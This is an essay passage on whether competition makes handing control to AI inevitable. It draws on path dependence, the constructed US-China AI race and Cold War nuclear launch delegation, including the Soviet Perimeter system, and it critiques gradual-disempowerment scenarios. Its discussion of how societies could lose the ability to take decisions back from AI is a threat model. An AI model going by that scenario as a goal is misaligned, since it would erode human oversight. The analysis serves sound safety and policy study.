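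Cowan (1990), in *Nuclear Power Reactors*, asked why light-water reactors dominated the market despite their reputation as the inferior technology. His main answer was that the US Navy had adopted light water early for submarines and developed it heavily, so it had a long head start by the time other designs were ready for the civilian market. Physics Today's *Why did the US abandon a lead in reactor design?* describes how Admiral Hyman Rickover's team adapted a naval design for the country's first nuclear power station, at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, because that was the fastest way to build one. The United States was under Cold War pressure to compete with the Soviet Union, and the plant was running in less than four years. Di Nucci (2019) traces the wider civilian industry to know-how that passed from military establishments to civilian agencies.

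Electric utilities then bought reactors before anybody could compare them properly. The US Department of Energy's *Innovation Pathway Study* (2017) found that two manufacturers lost heavily on 14 plants they sold as complete packages. The low prices led many utilities to underestimate what a plant cost. Utilities had ordered most of the plants they would ever operate before reliable figures were available for building and running the earliest commercial ones. Competition between manufacturers therefore did little to sort good designs from bad.

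This case is awkward for competitive determinism because the rivalry was real and intense. It favoured a reactor that would fit in a submarine and be ready soon, and the power companies inherited that design. The Air Force's demand for aircraft wings had shaped ordinary metalworking in a similar way. An armed force or a software company might likewise choose an AI system because it acts within a second, and hospitals and banks might later adopt the same kind of system because it has trained staff and cheap support. The advantage premise would then be true for the organisations that first chose the system but untested for those that adopted it later.

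The losses from choosing light water are harder to estimate. Understanding Society's *Technology lock-in accidents* (2018) holds that the choice blocked safer and more economical designs. But no country built those designs in comparable numbers, so the comparison relies partly on estimates. Liebowitz and Margolis could reasonably call this second-degree path dependence, because officials in the 1950s did not know what each design would cost after decades of use. The lock-in was also incomplete, since Britain ran gas-cooled reactors for decades and Canada built heavy-water ones, both with strong state support.

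### Why old systems are harder to change

The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied the growth of electric power networks, used the term "technological momentum" for the way large systems become harder to redirect as they grow and acquire trained staff, specialised equipment, suppliers and regulations written to fit them. Young systems are open to choice because their builders depend on investors, customers and officials who may want different things. Hughes thought constructivists describe young systems well and determinists mature ones. Understanding Society applies his term to light-water reactors, whose persistence it attributes to commercial, institutional and regulatory causes.

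In Arthur's model, buyers choose technology A only because it is worth more to them, and nobody defends it. Momentum also involves the many people whose jobs and investments depend on keeping a mature system, and who can lobby against a change that would benefit everyone else. Hughes did not think momentum made change impossible, but he expected change to require pressure on many parts of the system at once.

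### Has AI research locked itself in?

An accident of the kind Arthur described helped produce modern AI. Deep learning, which trains large neural networks on large amounts of data, advanced rapidly after 2012 partly because graphics chips designed for video games turned out to suit its calculations. This success attracted researchers, who wrote better software for those chips, and chip makers then designed new ones for deep learning.

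Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Stathoulopoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, looked for signs of this in a large collection of preprints. They found that the range of topics in AI research had stopped widening in recent years. Research involving companies was narrower than academic research but more influential, and company researchers tended to specialise in deep learning methods that need a lot of data and computing power.

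The study predates ChatGPT, so it describes an earlier period of AI research. Researchers may have crowded into deep learning because of its early lead or because it works better than the alternatives, and counting topics can't establish which. The study also provides little evidence about delegation, since two companies can use the same neural network while one lets it release software alone and the other has engineers review each change.

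That last point limits how far lock-in in research could force people to give up control. In Arthur's model, buying A does nothing to improve B. But a better AI coding model helps companies whether or not they review its changes. If every adopter of A improved both technologies equally, an early lead would not lock anyone in. Lock-in is a greater danger in what each company builds around the AI model. A company that drops review may develop automatic tests and procedures that are useful only without reviewers, while review tools stop improving because few people buy them.

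### How delegation could become hard to undo

Path dependence weakens the claim that delegating control to AI is inevitable. If supervised AI performs worse than unsupervised AI in some future market, that may be because fewer people used it early on. The premise that there is no alternative would then be true only because of earlier choices.

But once the premise is true, it doesn't matter to a firm how it became true. A buyer who faces A at 58 and B at 10 gains nothing from learning that five early customers decided the outcome. A bank that wanted to bring back its loan officers in 2040 would be in the same position if its rivals had spent fifteen years perfecting a system without them. Path dependence means that the choice is made earlier, and a critic who uses it to show that people are free to choose has to accept that they may later lose that freedom.

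David's explanation of the keyboard suggests how this could happen in lending. Brokers and accounting programs come to rely on getting an answer within a second, so a bank that takes a day no longer suits them. Software suppliers stop offering a version with a review step because few banks ask for it. Meanwhile the loan officers retire, and no one trains new ones. Strong's typists needed well over a hundred hours to regain their speed on a new keyboard. A bank might need years to rebuild the skill of judging loans, and would first have to find somebody who could still teach it.

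Lock-in does not require rivalry fierce enough to ruin a bank, so it can keep delegation in place even where the survival premise is false. This gives Kulveit and colleagues a stronger argument than their claim that those who resist will be displaced, because a society could become unable to take decisions back from AI even if no one had gone out of business.

On this view, acting early is also easier than acting late, although early on nobody knows which arrangement will prove better. Arthur admitted that governments can waste money by backing many unproven technologies. Keeping the ability to change course is a more modest aim than picking the winner. For example, a bank with 10,000 applications a month could have officers decide 1 percent of them without the AI system's help. At an hour each, this would take 100 hours a month, less than one full-time job, and the bank would still employ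 people who could tell when the system was wrong.

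## The view that belief in a race helps to create it

Some critics think talk of an AI race helps to create one, much as QWERTY spread partly because typists and offices each expected the other to use it. A forecast that nobody can stop rivals from racing gives investors a reason to fund the race, officials a reason to drop rules that might slow it, and rivals a reason to enter it.

If these critics are right, some of the pressure to hand control to AI comes from beliefs about that pressure. This matters most for the no-agreement premise, because rivals who wrongly believe the other side is determined to win are unlikely to seek an agreement.

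### A sound bank that fails

In "The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy" (1948), the sociologist Robert Merton described false beliefs that come true because people act on them. His best-known example is a bank that fails because its customers think it will.

Suppose a bank owes its depositors $100 million. It has $10 million in cash and $95 million in loans that borrowers will repay over several years. The bank is sound, but if it needs money today it can sell the loans for only half their value. It can survive withdrawals of $15 million by paying out its cash and selling $10 million of loans for $5 million, which leaves $85 million in loans against $85 million in deposits. If depositors withdraw more than that, the bank can't repay everyone who is left. A false rumour that the bank is failing therefore becomes true once people holding more than 15 percent of the deposits act on it.

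A depositor who knows the rumour is false still has to worry about the people who believe it. If she expects them to withdraw more than $15 million, she should withdraw her own money first. Merton noted that bank failures fell after the United States began to insure deposits in the 1930s. Insured depositors lost nothing by waiting, whatever they believed about the bank or expected other depositors to do.

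### What rivals take each other to be

Many scholars of international relations argue that states must compete for security because no world government will rescue one that trusts the wrong neighbour. Alexander Wendt disputed this in "Anarchy Is What States Make of It" (1992), arguing that the lack of a world government doesn't by itself make states enemies. In his view, states learn from one another's past behaviour whether to treat each other as enemies, competitors or friends. He later observed that 500 British nuclear weapons worry the United States less than five North Korean ones.

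Enmity between states can be self-fulfilling. One state arms out of caution, its neighbour sees a threat and arms too, and the first concludes it was right to be cautious. Wendt didn't think states could end such a rivalry just by deciding to see it differently, because by then each faces the other's weapons. He also accepted that one aggressive state can force peaceful ones to arm, especially if it appears before they have learned to trust each other.

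A small calculation shows when beliefs matter. Two governments each choose whether to hold back on AI or race. The figures are invented and show how much one government values each outcome.

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Hold back | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 8 | 4 |

If the government thinks its rival will race with probability *p*, it does better to hold back when

10(1 − *p*) > 8(1 − *p*) + 4*p*, which gives *p* < 1/3.

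In this example, a government holds back if it sees a 20 percent chance that its rival will race, but races if it puts that chance at 40 percent. If the rival reasons the same way, a campaign that raises both estimates from 20 to 40 percent can start a race that neither side wanted. Each side then gets a payoff of 4 instead of 10, and would get 0 if it stopped alone.

If the 8 were 12, the government would prefer winning alone to joint restraint. Racing would then be better at every value of *p*, so no reassurance about the rival would help. The constructivist argument therefore works only if the rivals prefer joint restraint to winning alone. Race talk can change that preference too. If it persuades a government that the first country to build advanced AI will dominate the world for good, that government will value winning alone more highly.

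### Is there a race with China?

Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh first made this argument about AI at length in 2018. As *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019) summarises it, the story of an AI race creates risks beyond those of an actual race. People who believe the story may treat ethical considerations as impediments and stop cooperating with researchers elsewhere. However, *The Ethics of AI Ethics* also holds that a real race had long since begun.

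Some of the early talk of an AI race came from outside the United States. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) cites Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh on the growth of "arms race" rhetoric. Its typical example is Vladimir Putin's remark in September 2017 that whoever leads in AI will lead the world. It also mentions China's plan, issued that July, to become the global leader in AI by 2030.

Ó hÉigeartaigh's later, narrower claim concerns a race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people across a wide range of tasks. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) quotes his conclusion that the story of China's part in such a race "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". In *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence*, he says that the companies racing towards AGI are American.

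He and three co-authors gathered evidence for a paper, and one of them drew on it for a 2026 article in Transformer, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The article points out that China's AI+ Initiative, the country's most comprehensive AI strategy, aims to spread AI through industry and never mentions AGI or superintelligence. The five-year plan released in March 2026 mentions general AI, but only as something to explore. The government has made no concerted effort to centralise computing power, which a state AGI project of the kind Americans imagine would need. The heads of several Chinese companies say they want AGI, but they have far less money than their American rivals. Zhipu AI had raised about $2 billion, while Microsoft alone had invested $13 billion in OpenAI.

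This is good evidence that the Chinese government has not publicly organised its policy around AGI. It is weaker evidence about what the government wants, because it could have secret projects, and Chinese developers might spend more if the United States let them buy the best chips.

Rivals can race to hand control to AI without racing to build AGI. Transformer quotes Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution as saying that Chinese developers are racing in other ways, including over how widely people adopt AI. A Chinese manufacturer that lets AI run its purchasing puts more direct pressure on American manufacturers than a laboratory that hopes to build AGI one day. The AGI race with China could be largely an American invention even if the rivalry over adoption is real.

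### Who gains from the talk

Transformer has more detailed evidence on who profits. In 2018, after a scandal over Facebook users' data, Mark Zuckerberg told the US Senate that restricting American work in areas like facial recognition would leave the country behind China. Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States, and his company received a $249 million defence deal in 2022. The Pentagon's request for AI funding rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote a widely read essay in 2024 calling for a trillion-dollar programme of data centres and power plants to beat China. He then started a hedge fund that invests mainly in energy companies, chips and data centres, and reportedly manages over $1.5 billion. *Deep Hype in Artificial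 General Intelligence* (2025) cites Stargate, a $500 billion infrastructure project that its supporters justify by the need to stay competitive.

Companies have also cited the race with China to oppose regulation. When California considered SB 1047, a bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website warning that the bill would let China take the lead. OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comments on the Trump administration's AI plan and invoked it in every proposal, including one to loosen copyright rules. Lawfare found the same argument in advertisements for a moratorium on state AI laws. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) documents US senators from both parties talking of beating China.

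A New Yorker report cited by Transformer gives the most direct evidence that talk of a race was a way to raise money. In 2017, Sam Altman of OpenAI warned American intelligence officials about a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said his company would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official later concluded that the warning was a sales pitch, though that is only one person's judgement.

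Most of the remaining evidence shows only that talk of a race coincided with spending on AI. The Pentagon might have bought more AI anyway. The companies also want different things from the race. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues for tighter export controls so that China doesn't build powerful AI first, whereas Nvidia, which makes the chips, says America wins by selling its technology to the world. It seems unlikely that a single interest group created the idea of a race. The idea more likely caught on because it was useful to almost anyone who wanted something from Washington.

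Officials also seem to have believed in a race. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation they had with President Biden's senior staff came back to China. *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative* (He and Heeks, 2025) attributes the idea of an AI cold war largely to officials and policy experts who regard AI as vital to national security because it has both civilian and military uses. According to *Against racing to AGI* (2025), a congressional commission advised Congress in 2024 to set up a programme like the Manhattan Project to acquire AGI.

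Transformer also has a connection to the story, which it discloses. Its main funder, formerly Open Philanthropy, funded two of the research organisations that the article says shaped the Biden administration's China policy.

Vertesi, boyd and colleagues (2026), in *Reckoning with the Political Economy of AI*, give a more general account, describing the market for AI as "both found and made". Technology companies and their investors were already rich and well connected when ChatGPT appeared, and they then worked to persuade regulators, customers and competitors to go along with their plans. Vertesi and colleagues list inevitability among five "decoys" that draw attention away from how these companies gain wealth and power, and they think critics can unintentionally make a decoy more effective. A warning that rivalry will force everyone to hand over control could have this effect if readers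 conclude that resisting is pointless.

### Belief in AGI as a source of pressure

The American companies would have a reason to race each other even if nobody mentioned China, because many of the people who run them believe that AGI is coming. *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) traces the history of that belief. In 1983 the computer scientist and novelist Vernor Vinge published the first claim that a "singularity", a point at which machines transform human life beyond recognition, was inevitable. Ten years later he added that the advantage of building superintelligent machines was so great that people would stop at nothing to build them first. The inventor Ray Kurzweil later turned the growth of computing power into a law and applied it to the whole history of the universe. Fisher and Severini see the same pattern in Altman, who has called the coming progress "unstoppable".

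They argue that this confidence rests on assumptions nobody can prove, including that machines can be truly intelligent and that progress will stay exponential. Long-range forecasts have a poor record, whether they assume that growth will continue or level off. In the early twentieth century, the historian Henry Adams extrapolated from the growth of coal output and expected progress to become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025. In 2005 Theodore Modis, who thinks that growth curves level off, expected internet use to settle at around 72 percent, but in the United States it is now about 92 percent. Surveys of experts don't settle the matter either. In the surveys that the philosopher Nick Bostrom relied on in 2014, about 68 percent of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveys' creators.

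Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will largely be because enough powerful competitors believed it was. Their evidence is a history of ideas, which shows that influential people held this belief long before anyone could have tested it. To show that the belief changed what companies did, they would need evidence such as budgets or board minutes. AI systems have improved a great deal since they wrote in January 2025, but that doesn't show whether companies correctly predicted the progress or produced it by spending as though it were coming.

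### Can a warning defeat itself?

A prediction can also prevent what it predicts. If a radio station forecasts a traffic jam, enough drivers may stay at home to prevent it. Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences argues in *Why do we need social singularity?* (August 2026) that warnings about AI could work the same way. He criticises two accounts of gradual catastrophe, the one by Kulveit and colleagues and another by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, in which many smaller harms add up until society collapses.

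His main complaint is that both accounts include only reinforcing feedback, in which each loss of human influence makes the next more likely. He thinks they leave out the feedback that would slow or reverse the process, and he blames technological determinism for the omission.

People respond to what they think AI is doing, which may differ from what it is doing. Jedlička illustrates this with Merton's bank run. A company might lay off staff because of its own bad decisions, but if the public blames AI, the political effect is the same as if AI had caused the layoffs.

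Jedlička also expects people to organise against AI. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and farm workers attacked threshing machines in the 1830s. Today's opponents of AI have gone on hunger strike and tried to corrupt training data, and unions in the creative industries have struck for protective rules. Jedlička thinks the workers now at risk may be better at organising than earlier ones because many are highly skilled professionals. He imagines a conflict between "AI-loyalists", whose jobs and investments depend on AI, and "anti-AI radicals", who have lost work or independence because of it.

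Jedlička also expects AI to spread at different speeds in different countries, because the European Union has stronger protections for workers and stricter AI laws than the United States, and China's Communist Party can control both deployment and public debate. He expects some people to grow attached to AI companions or carers and defend them, and others to rebel because they feel that the systems limit their freedom.

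He uses the term "social singularity" for the point when responses to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI's development. This could happen before the breakthrough and might prevent it. The pauses and public appeals by AI developers in 2026 could be early signs, though nobody yet knows whether they will change much.

Jedlička says his mechanisms and historical analogies don't amount to a predictive model. He accepts that events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before any revolt, and that a failed revolt might strengthen the existing order. He also admits that the machine-breakers' direct effects were often short-lived.

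### What Kulveit and colleagues wrote

Jedlička overstates the charge that Kulveit and colleagues leave out corrective feedback. They ask whether people would notice what was happening and coordinate to stop it, and they answer "Not necessarily". They discuss how the economy, culture and the state might correct one another, and why this could fail. A government that taxed AI profits to support people who had lost their jobs, for instance, would repair some of the economic damage but leave those people dependent on the state. They also describe how societies develop "cultural antibodies" to dangers such as spam and online radicalisation, but they expect AI to change culture too quickly for the antibodies to form. Their account therefore includes feedback that slows the process, though they expect it to be too weak to stop it. A fairer criticism would be that they argue this without measuring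 the strength of the feedback or of the forces it opposes.

They also give interpretation some role. They call culture "reflective" and say people can guide it deliberately. They argue that firms and workers will stop investing in skills they expect machines to take over, which is a self-fulfilling belief because losing those skills makes the takeover more likely. But this belief, too, worsens the loss of influence, and they pay much less attention to expectations that could work against AI.

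Jedlička is largely right about resistance. Kulveit and colleagues recognise that the threat of protest and revolution restrains governments, but suggest that a state with sufficiently advanced AI might predict and shut down unrest. That would happen late in their scenario. People who lose their jobs could protest years earlier, while the state still needed human police officers, soldiers and taxpayers. According to Kulveit and colleagues' own theory, a state that depends on its people has to listen to them. Kulveit and colleagues don't explain how societies would get through that period without a serious political fight.

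He is less fair about their comparison of people to cattle on an industrial farm, which he cites as a sign that they expect AI systems to neutralise or placate everyone. The original comparison is about people who can no longer understand or influence an AI-run economy, in the more extreme of two economic scenarios.

The disagreement about countries is ultimately about the survival premise. Kulveit and colleagues call the outcome "global and permanent", but they also consider countries that choose to hold back, and worry that these will have weaker economies. Jedlička shows that countries will probably differ, but to answer this worry he would also have to show that a country that adopts AI slowly can withstand one that adopts it quickly.

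### Why a constructed race can still bind

Even if Silicon Valley invented the race, that would not refute the competitive argument, because a claim can be true even if the people making it benefit from it. People who believe in the race can also accuse their critics of self-interest. Marc Andreessen, whose firm opposed the Californian bill, has accused some of those who warn about AI of wanting regulation because it would protect their companies from new competitors. A speaker's interest is a reason to check the claim against other evidence.

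A shared belief also constrains people who don't share it. A depositor who knows that her bank is sound still has to join the queue if the others are about to withdraw their money. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* makes the same point about China, which may feel compelled to race if the story of a race takes hold, even if it is not racing now. This is the core of the constructivist argument, which suggests that rivals could stop together but gives each of them little reason to think it could safely stop alone.

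A change of language also cannot close a gap in capability. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Graylin questions whether the first country to reach AGI would win a permanent advantage, but accepts that the competition and its risks are real. If one air force can find targets ten times faster than another, the slower one is in danger however its government describes the relationship. Wendt uses British and North Korean weapons to show that a capability becomes threatening only when combined with a view of the other side's intentions. But a government can change its intentions within months, while its neighbour may need years to build a matching force.

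The size and duration of the gap also matter. Lawfare argues that the race metaphor is wrong, partly because AI competition has no finish line and rivals quickly copy and reverse-engineer what the leader has learned. If that is so, a country that holds back can catch up later, and the 0 in the table is too low. Raising it to 3 means the government needs less trust in its rival to hold back. It should do so as long as it thinks the rival is less than two-thirds likely to race, instead of one-third.

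### Telling a constructed race from a real one

The order of events is useful evidence. If China began to concentrate its computing power on AGI only after American officials had announced a race and cut off its supply of chips, that would suggest the belief helped to create the rivalry. If Chinese records showed an AGI programme that began earlier and for its own reasons, American officials would have been describing an existing race. The public record is mixed. In 2017 China announced its ambition to lead in AI, and American alarm followed, but the emphasis on AGI seems to have come mainly from the United States.

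Comparing what governments fear with what their rivals can do would also help. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) cites evidence that Western observers have overestimated Chinese progress. When the Chinese company DeepSeek released a strong model in January 2025, American technology shares fell sharply, but later analysis suggested that the model's performance could have been predicted from existing trends. The paper recommends that any government AGI project spend heavily on intelligence about its rivals, because a false belief in a race could lead it to take dangerous risks.

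Governments' actions can show how seriously they take their own claims. The United States has allowed Nvidia to ship its H200 chips to China under certain conditions. If the US government were sure that the first country to reach AGI would rule the world, it would be unlikely to let its rival buy the means to get there. The decision fits better with ordinary commercial competition, in which both sides can do well.

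The clearest test would be to give the rivals reliable information about each other, for example by having inspectors confirm that neither country was training systems above an agreed size. If both governments then held back, their fear of each other had been driving the race, as in the first version of the table. A government that raced anyway would be doing so because it wanted to win, and correcting its beliefs about the other side would not stop it.

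## Crux: how much choice survives inside an arms race?

If rivalry takes away anyone's choice, it should do so when two governments each think the other may attack, since neither can appeal to a court or recover from a big enough mistake. The United States and the Soviet Union were in this position for about forty years. Their rivalry may have determined which weapons they built. It may also have determined who, or what, could fire them, which is a separate issue and one closer to delegating control.

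### The open door

The military historian Alex Roland (2009), in *War and Technology*, calls technological determinism a "red herring". He prefers the medievalist Lynn White's image, in which technology opens a door and people decide whether to go through it. White's example was the stirrup, which he thought let an armoured rider lean into his lance with irresistible force. The Frankish ruler Charles Martel gave confiscated church land to a new class of mounted warriors, but White didn't think the stirrup would have produced feudalism in every society that acquired it.

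Roland adds that somebody has to develop a technology before anyone can use it, and that people who want to use it may pay others to develop it. Between the world wars, for example, Britain and the United States, separated from continental Europe by sea, developed long-range bombers, while the main continental powers concentrated on fighters.

Another of Roland's examples fits determinism better. After chariots appeared in the Levant in the eighteenth century BCE, states "either adopted chariots or ceased to compete in interstate war". At Kadesh in 1275 BCE, the Egyptians and Hittites fielded an estimated 5,000 of them. Within a century the chariot had lost its dominance, for reasons historians still dispute, and Roland concludes that its apparent determinism had disappeared. But its later decline didn't help a king in 1500 BCE, who needed chariots to fight other kings. States were free to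 refuse chariots, as Roland says, but for about five hundred years any state that did so had to give up competing in interstate war.

Military historians seldom discuss determinism explicitly. Walton (2019), in *Technological determinism(s) and the study of war*, warns that they can still slip into it, especially when they write about military "revolutions" in which a new technology transforms war. This is a reason to prefer close studies of how particular weapons came about over general histories in which the better weapon wins.

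### How missile accuracy became a goal

One of the closest studies is *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), in which the sociologist Donald MacKenzie traced the development of guidance systems across a series of American nuclear missiles. He argued that accuracy improved because particular organisations wanted it and paid for it, not as a natural or inevitable result of technical change.

The accuracy a missile needs depends on its target. A warhead aimed at a city can miss by a kilometre and still destroy most of it, but one aimed at a missile in a concrete silo has to land within a few hundred metres. The US Air Force wanted to be able to destroy Soviet silos, a mission that also distinguished its missiles from the Navy's. The Navy's first submarine missile, Polaris, went to sea in 1960 as a threat to cities, so the Navy had less reason to pursue the highest accuracy. The Navy's stance changed over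 the following decades, and its Trident II missile, which entered service in 1990, can destroy silos.

People within each service also disagreed. Some Air Force officers preferred bombers to missiles, and the MIT laboratory that designed much of the guidance equipment kept promoting more precise instruments.

MacKenzie's most vivid example is the American war plans of early 1961, which supposedly assigned 170 nuclear weapons to Moscow, chiefly because no branch of the armed services would give up the Soviet capital for a less prestigious target. In the same passage, which Beauman (2020) reproduces, MacKenzie warns that the story is not well documented and may not be entirely accurate.

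Soviet designers took another route to much the same military capability. Suppose a warhead destroys any silo within a distance *R*, and half of all warheads land within a distance *C* of their target. The chance that one warhead destroys the silo is then roughly

*P* = 1 − (½)^*k*, where *k* = (*R*/*C*)².

If *R* and *C* are both 300 metres, the chance is 50 percent. Better guidance that halves *C* to 150 metres raises it to 94 percent. Doubling *R* to 600 metres has the same effect but takes about eight times the explosive power, because *R* grows only with the cube root of explosive power. Soviet rockets were generally larger and could lift heavier warheads, so their designers could make up for less precise instruments. In the 1970s, Soviet submarine missiles also began to correct their course by sighting a star, several years before American ones did.

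The evidence for accuracy was open to dispute. American crews fired test missiles from California towards the Marshall Islands, but in a war the missiles would have flown north over the Arctic, where the pull of gravity differs slightly. Engineers had to infer wartime performance from the test flights. Supporters of crewed bombers, who had their own budgets to defend, were among those who doubted the inference, and nobody could run the experiment that would have settled it. Loukissas (2006), in *Reading Response*, quotes MacKenzie's question of whether any technical sphere is "genuinely insulated from politics". The dispute over test flights is a good reason to ask, but it was only about whether a missile could hit a silo, as no one seriously doubted that it could hit a city.

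### What the rivalry did settle

Despite all this, both countries built arsenals that peaked at tens of thousands of nuclear warheads each, and their missiles became steadily more accurate.

The history of one guidance programme can support either side. According to the Nuclear Weapon Archive, an engineer at the MIT laboratory conceived a very accurate floating-sphere instrument in the late 1950s, and the Air Force later paid to develop it. The government ended the programme in 1969, but it resumed under another name as a way of measuring a missile's position, and the instrument flew on a test missile in 1976 alongside the ordinary guidance system. A determinist can say that cancellation only delayed a technology the rivalry made necessary. MacKenzie's approach suggests that the technology survived because its supporters found another way to fund it.

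Both can be right. Dafoe argues that free choices about details can add up to a predictable pattern at a larger scale, and missile guidance fits this argument well. Anyone who knew in 1955 that the United States and the Soviet Union would be hostile for decades could have predicted large missile forces, but not that the Soviet Union would be the first to put star sights on its submarine missiles.

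Some of the pressure came from misreading the other side. In *The Window of Vulnerability That Wasn't* (2008), Pavel Podvig identifies the Soviet missile programme of the 1970s, and the sense of vulnerability it caused in the United States, as a key development in the slide towards confrontation. He later argues in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that Americans saw the programme as an attempt to gain a first-strike capability, although the Soviet Union had neither the means nor a plan to disarm the United States.

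China's history also suggests that the superpowers built larger nuclear arsenals than their rivalry required. China was on bad terms with both at times, yet for decades it kept a small arsenal and stored most warheads apart from their missiles, and nobody attacked it with nuclear weapons. It has expanded its arsenal quickly in recent years, however, so its earlier restraint may have depended on poverty or on feeling fairly safe.

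### Eight minutes to decide

Launch on warning means firing missiles when sensors indicate an attack, before the first enemy warhead lands. Rivalry encourages it because missiles that stay in their silos may be destroyed. A person still decides whether to launch, but quickly and with little information beyond the sensor data.

The radars the United States deployed in the early 1960s gave about fifteen minutes' warning. A 1975 RAND study estimated that American missiles would reach high altitude about seven minutes after the president decided to launch them. That leaves roughly eight minutes for officers to assess the alarm and reach the president, and for the president to decide. Satellites later added some time.

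*Launch on Warning Nuclear Strategy and Its Insider Critics* (2019), a National Security Archive collection, documents a long argument about whether to accept launch on warning. Around 1960, government analysts objected that a bomber can be recalled after a false alarm but a missile can't. When General Bernard Schriever cited launch on warning to justify buying satellites, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara was furious, according to a witness. McNamara said the country would never do it while he held the job, even if it needed 10,000 missiles to be sure that enough survived. Building that many would have been expensive, but it would have let a president wait before launching.

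Supporters of a faster response gained ground in the late 1970s. President Carter's defence secretary, Harold Brown, backed adding a version of launch on warning to the war plan because he thought it would discourage an attack. In 1979 William Odom, a White House adviser, argued for removing the option. He said that the warning systems weren't good enough and that American missiles would hit empty Soviet silos. The government ignored his advice. President Reagan's policy was to leave Soviet planners uncertain about launch on warning without relying on it irrevocably. George W. Bush and Barack Obama both criticised the posture but did not change it.

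Odom's worry was realistic, since false alarms put American forces on alert in 1979 and 1980. *False Warnings of Soviet Missile Attacks*, a collection of declassified papers, covers these alarms, and *Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023) draws on that collection.

Rivalry pushed the United States towards speed, and two decades of internal opposition failed to keep the option out of the plan. But the decision to launch stayed with the president. The American record is good evidence of what officials argued, though the date when the military thought it could launch in time is still classified.

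### Waiting for the explosions

The Soviet Union faced the same rival and initially made a different choice. In the second half of the 1960s, competing missile designers disagreed so sharply about strategy that people called the dispute the "small civil war". A government commission considered launch on warning and rejected it. According to Podvig, the commission recommended absorbing an attack and then retaliating.

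Under the procedure that followed, the missiles physically could not carry out a launch order in peacetime. If an alarm seemed serious, the leaders could send a "preliminary command", which connected the system but launched nothing. The General Staff would then wait for confirmation, normally the detection of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. Even after that, the leaders could decide not to respond, for example if a single explosion looked like an accident.

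Waiting was possible because deterrence doesn't reward the faster side as a market might. One Soviet document suggests that planners expected to lose roughly 85 percent of their mobile launchers to an American attack, yet counted on the rest to destroy 80 targets in the United States. A country that can retaliate on that scale has little to gain from firing first or fastest. The competitive argument's survival premise was therefore false for launch on warning, at least while enough missiles would survive an attack.

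Geography and American technology also affected the choice. Soviet radars couldn't detect incoming missiles early enough to leave useful time for a decision, and American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to disarm the Soviet Union. As those missiles became more accurate, waiting became riskier. In the early 1980s the Soviet Union began preparing to launch after the first explosions, while an attack was still under way. American accuracy probably contributed to this change. If so, a capability that owed much to quarrels between the American armed services put real pressure on Soviet commanders.

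Podvig's account relies heavily on memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories because documents are scarce. Russia's present procedures are even less certain. Its 2020 doctrine allows it to use nuclear weapons if it has reliable data that missiles are on their way, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive launch of other air and space weapons. Podvig notes that Russia may intend such statements to keep an attacker guessing.

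### If the leaders are dead

A government that waits for nuclear weapons to explode before retaliating may lose its leaders before they can give the order. One solution is to delegate launch authority in advance. In the late 1950s President Eisenhower authorised certain senior commanders to use nuclear weapons if they could not reach him during an attack. According to Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer cited by the National Security Archive, commanders with such instructions had to wait for confirmation of an attack. Fear of a rival's first strike therefore spread control more widely, but only among people. Later versions of the instructions are largely secret, so outsiders can't say how far the practice extends today.

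In 1962 President Kennedy ordered coded locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe, partly because allied troops were close to many of them. A crew without the code could not arm the weapon. The locks could slightly delay a response, and some commanders resisted them for that reason. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, later claimed that the Air Force had set the launch codes for its long-range missiles to a row of zeros, which the Air Force has disputed. American missile submarines had no comparable locks during the Cold War, because a submarine might be out of contact when it needed the code. Early Soviet weapons had no such locks either, but specialised units kept most of them in separate storage. The same rivalry thus allowed quite different ways of controlling the weapons.

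The Soviet Perimeter system is the closest historical precedent for letting a machine decide whether to launch nuclear weapons. Its rockets could transmit launch orders directly to missile silos if an attack destroyed ordinary communications. A reserve command post could issue the order only after the leaders had sent a preliminary command and the post had confirmed nuclear explosions and the loss of both the leadership and the General Staff's command post.

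Sources disagree about whether people at the reserve post had any real choice. Blair (1993), in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons*, wrote that Perimeter, often called "Dead Hand", could launch thousands of warheads automatically if the top commanders were killed. RAND describes it as an automated system that allows a launch without real-time commands from national leaders. Podvig says that it is a communication system without an automatic response, and that someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation.

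Podvig has the better evidence. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006) presents an internal Central Committee document from 1985 by Oleg Belyakov, who ran the department in charge of the arms industry. Belyakov complained that a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory system had received too little attention, which he is unlikely to have written if the system already existed. He also wanted the Soviet Union to tell its adversary when it switched the system on, since the system could not deter an adversary who didn't know about it. Podvig concludes that too few leaders supported the idea and that the Soviet Union never operated in a fully automated mode. The document can't show what Russia did later, and Podvig says nobody knows how much autonomy the operators of the reserve post would have had.

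Rivalry clearly produced the proposal, because it arose from fear that an American strike would kill the leadership. The leaders apparently still preferred to leave the final step to officers. Perimeter may even have helped them wait, because a leader who trusts that retaliation will follow his death has less reason to launch on an alarm that might be false.

### What people did with bad alarms

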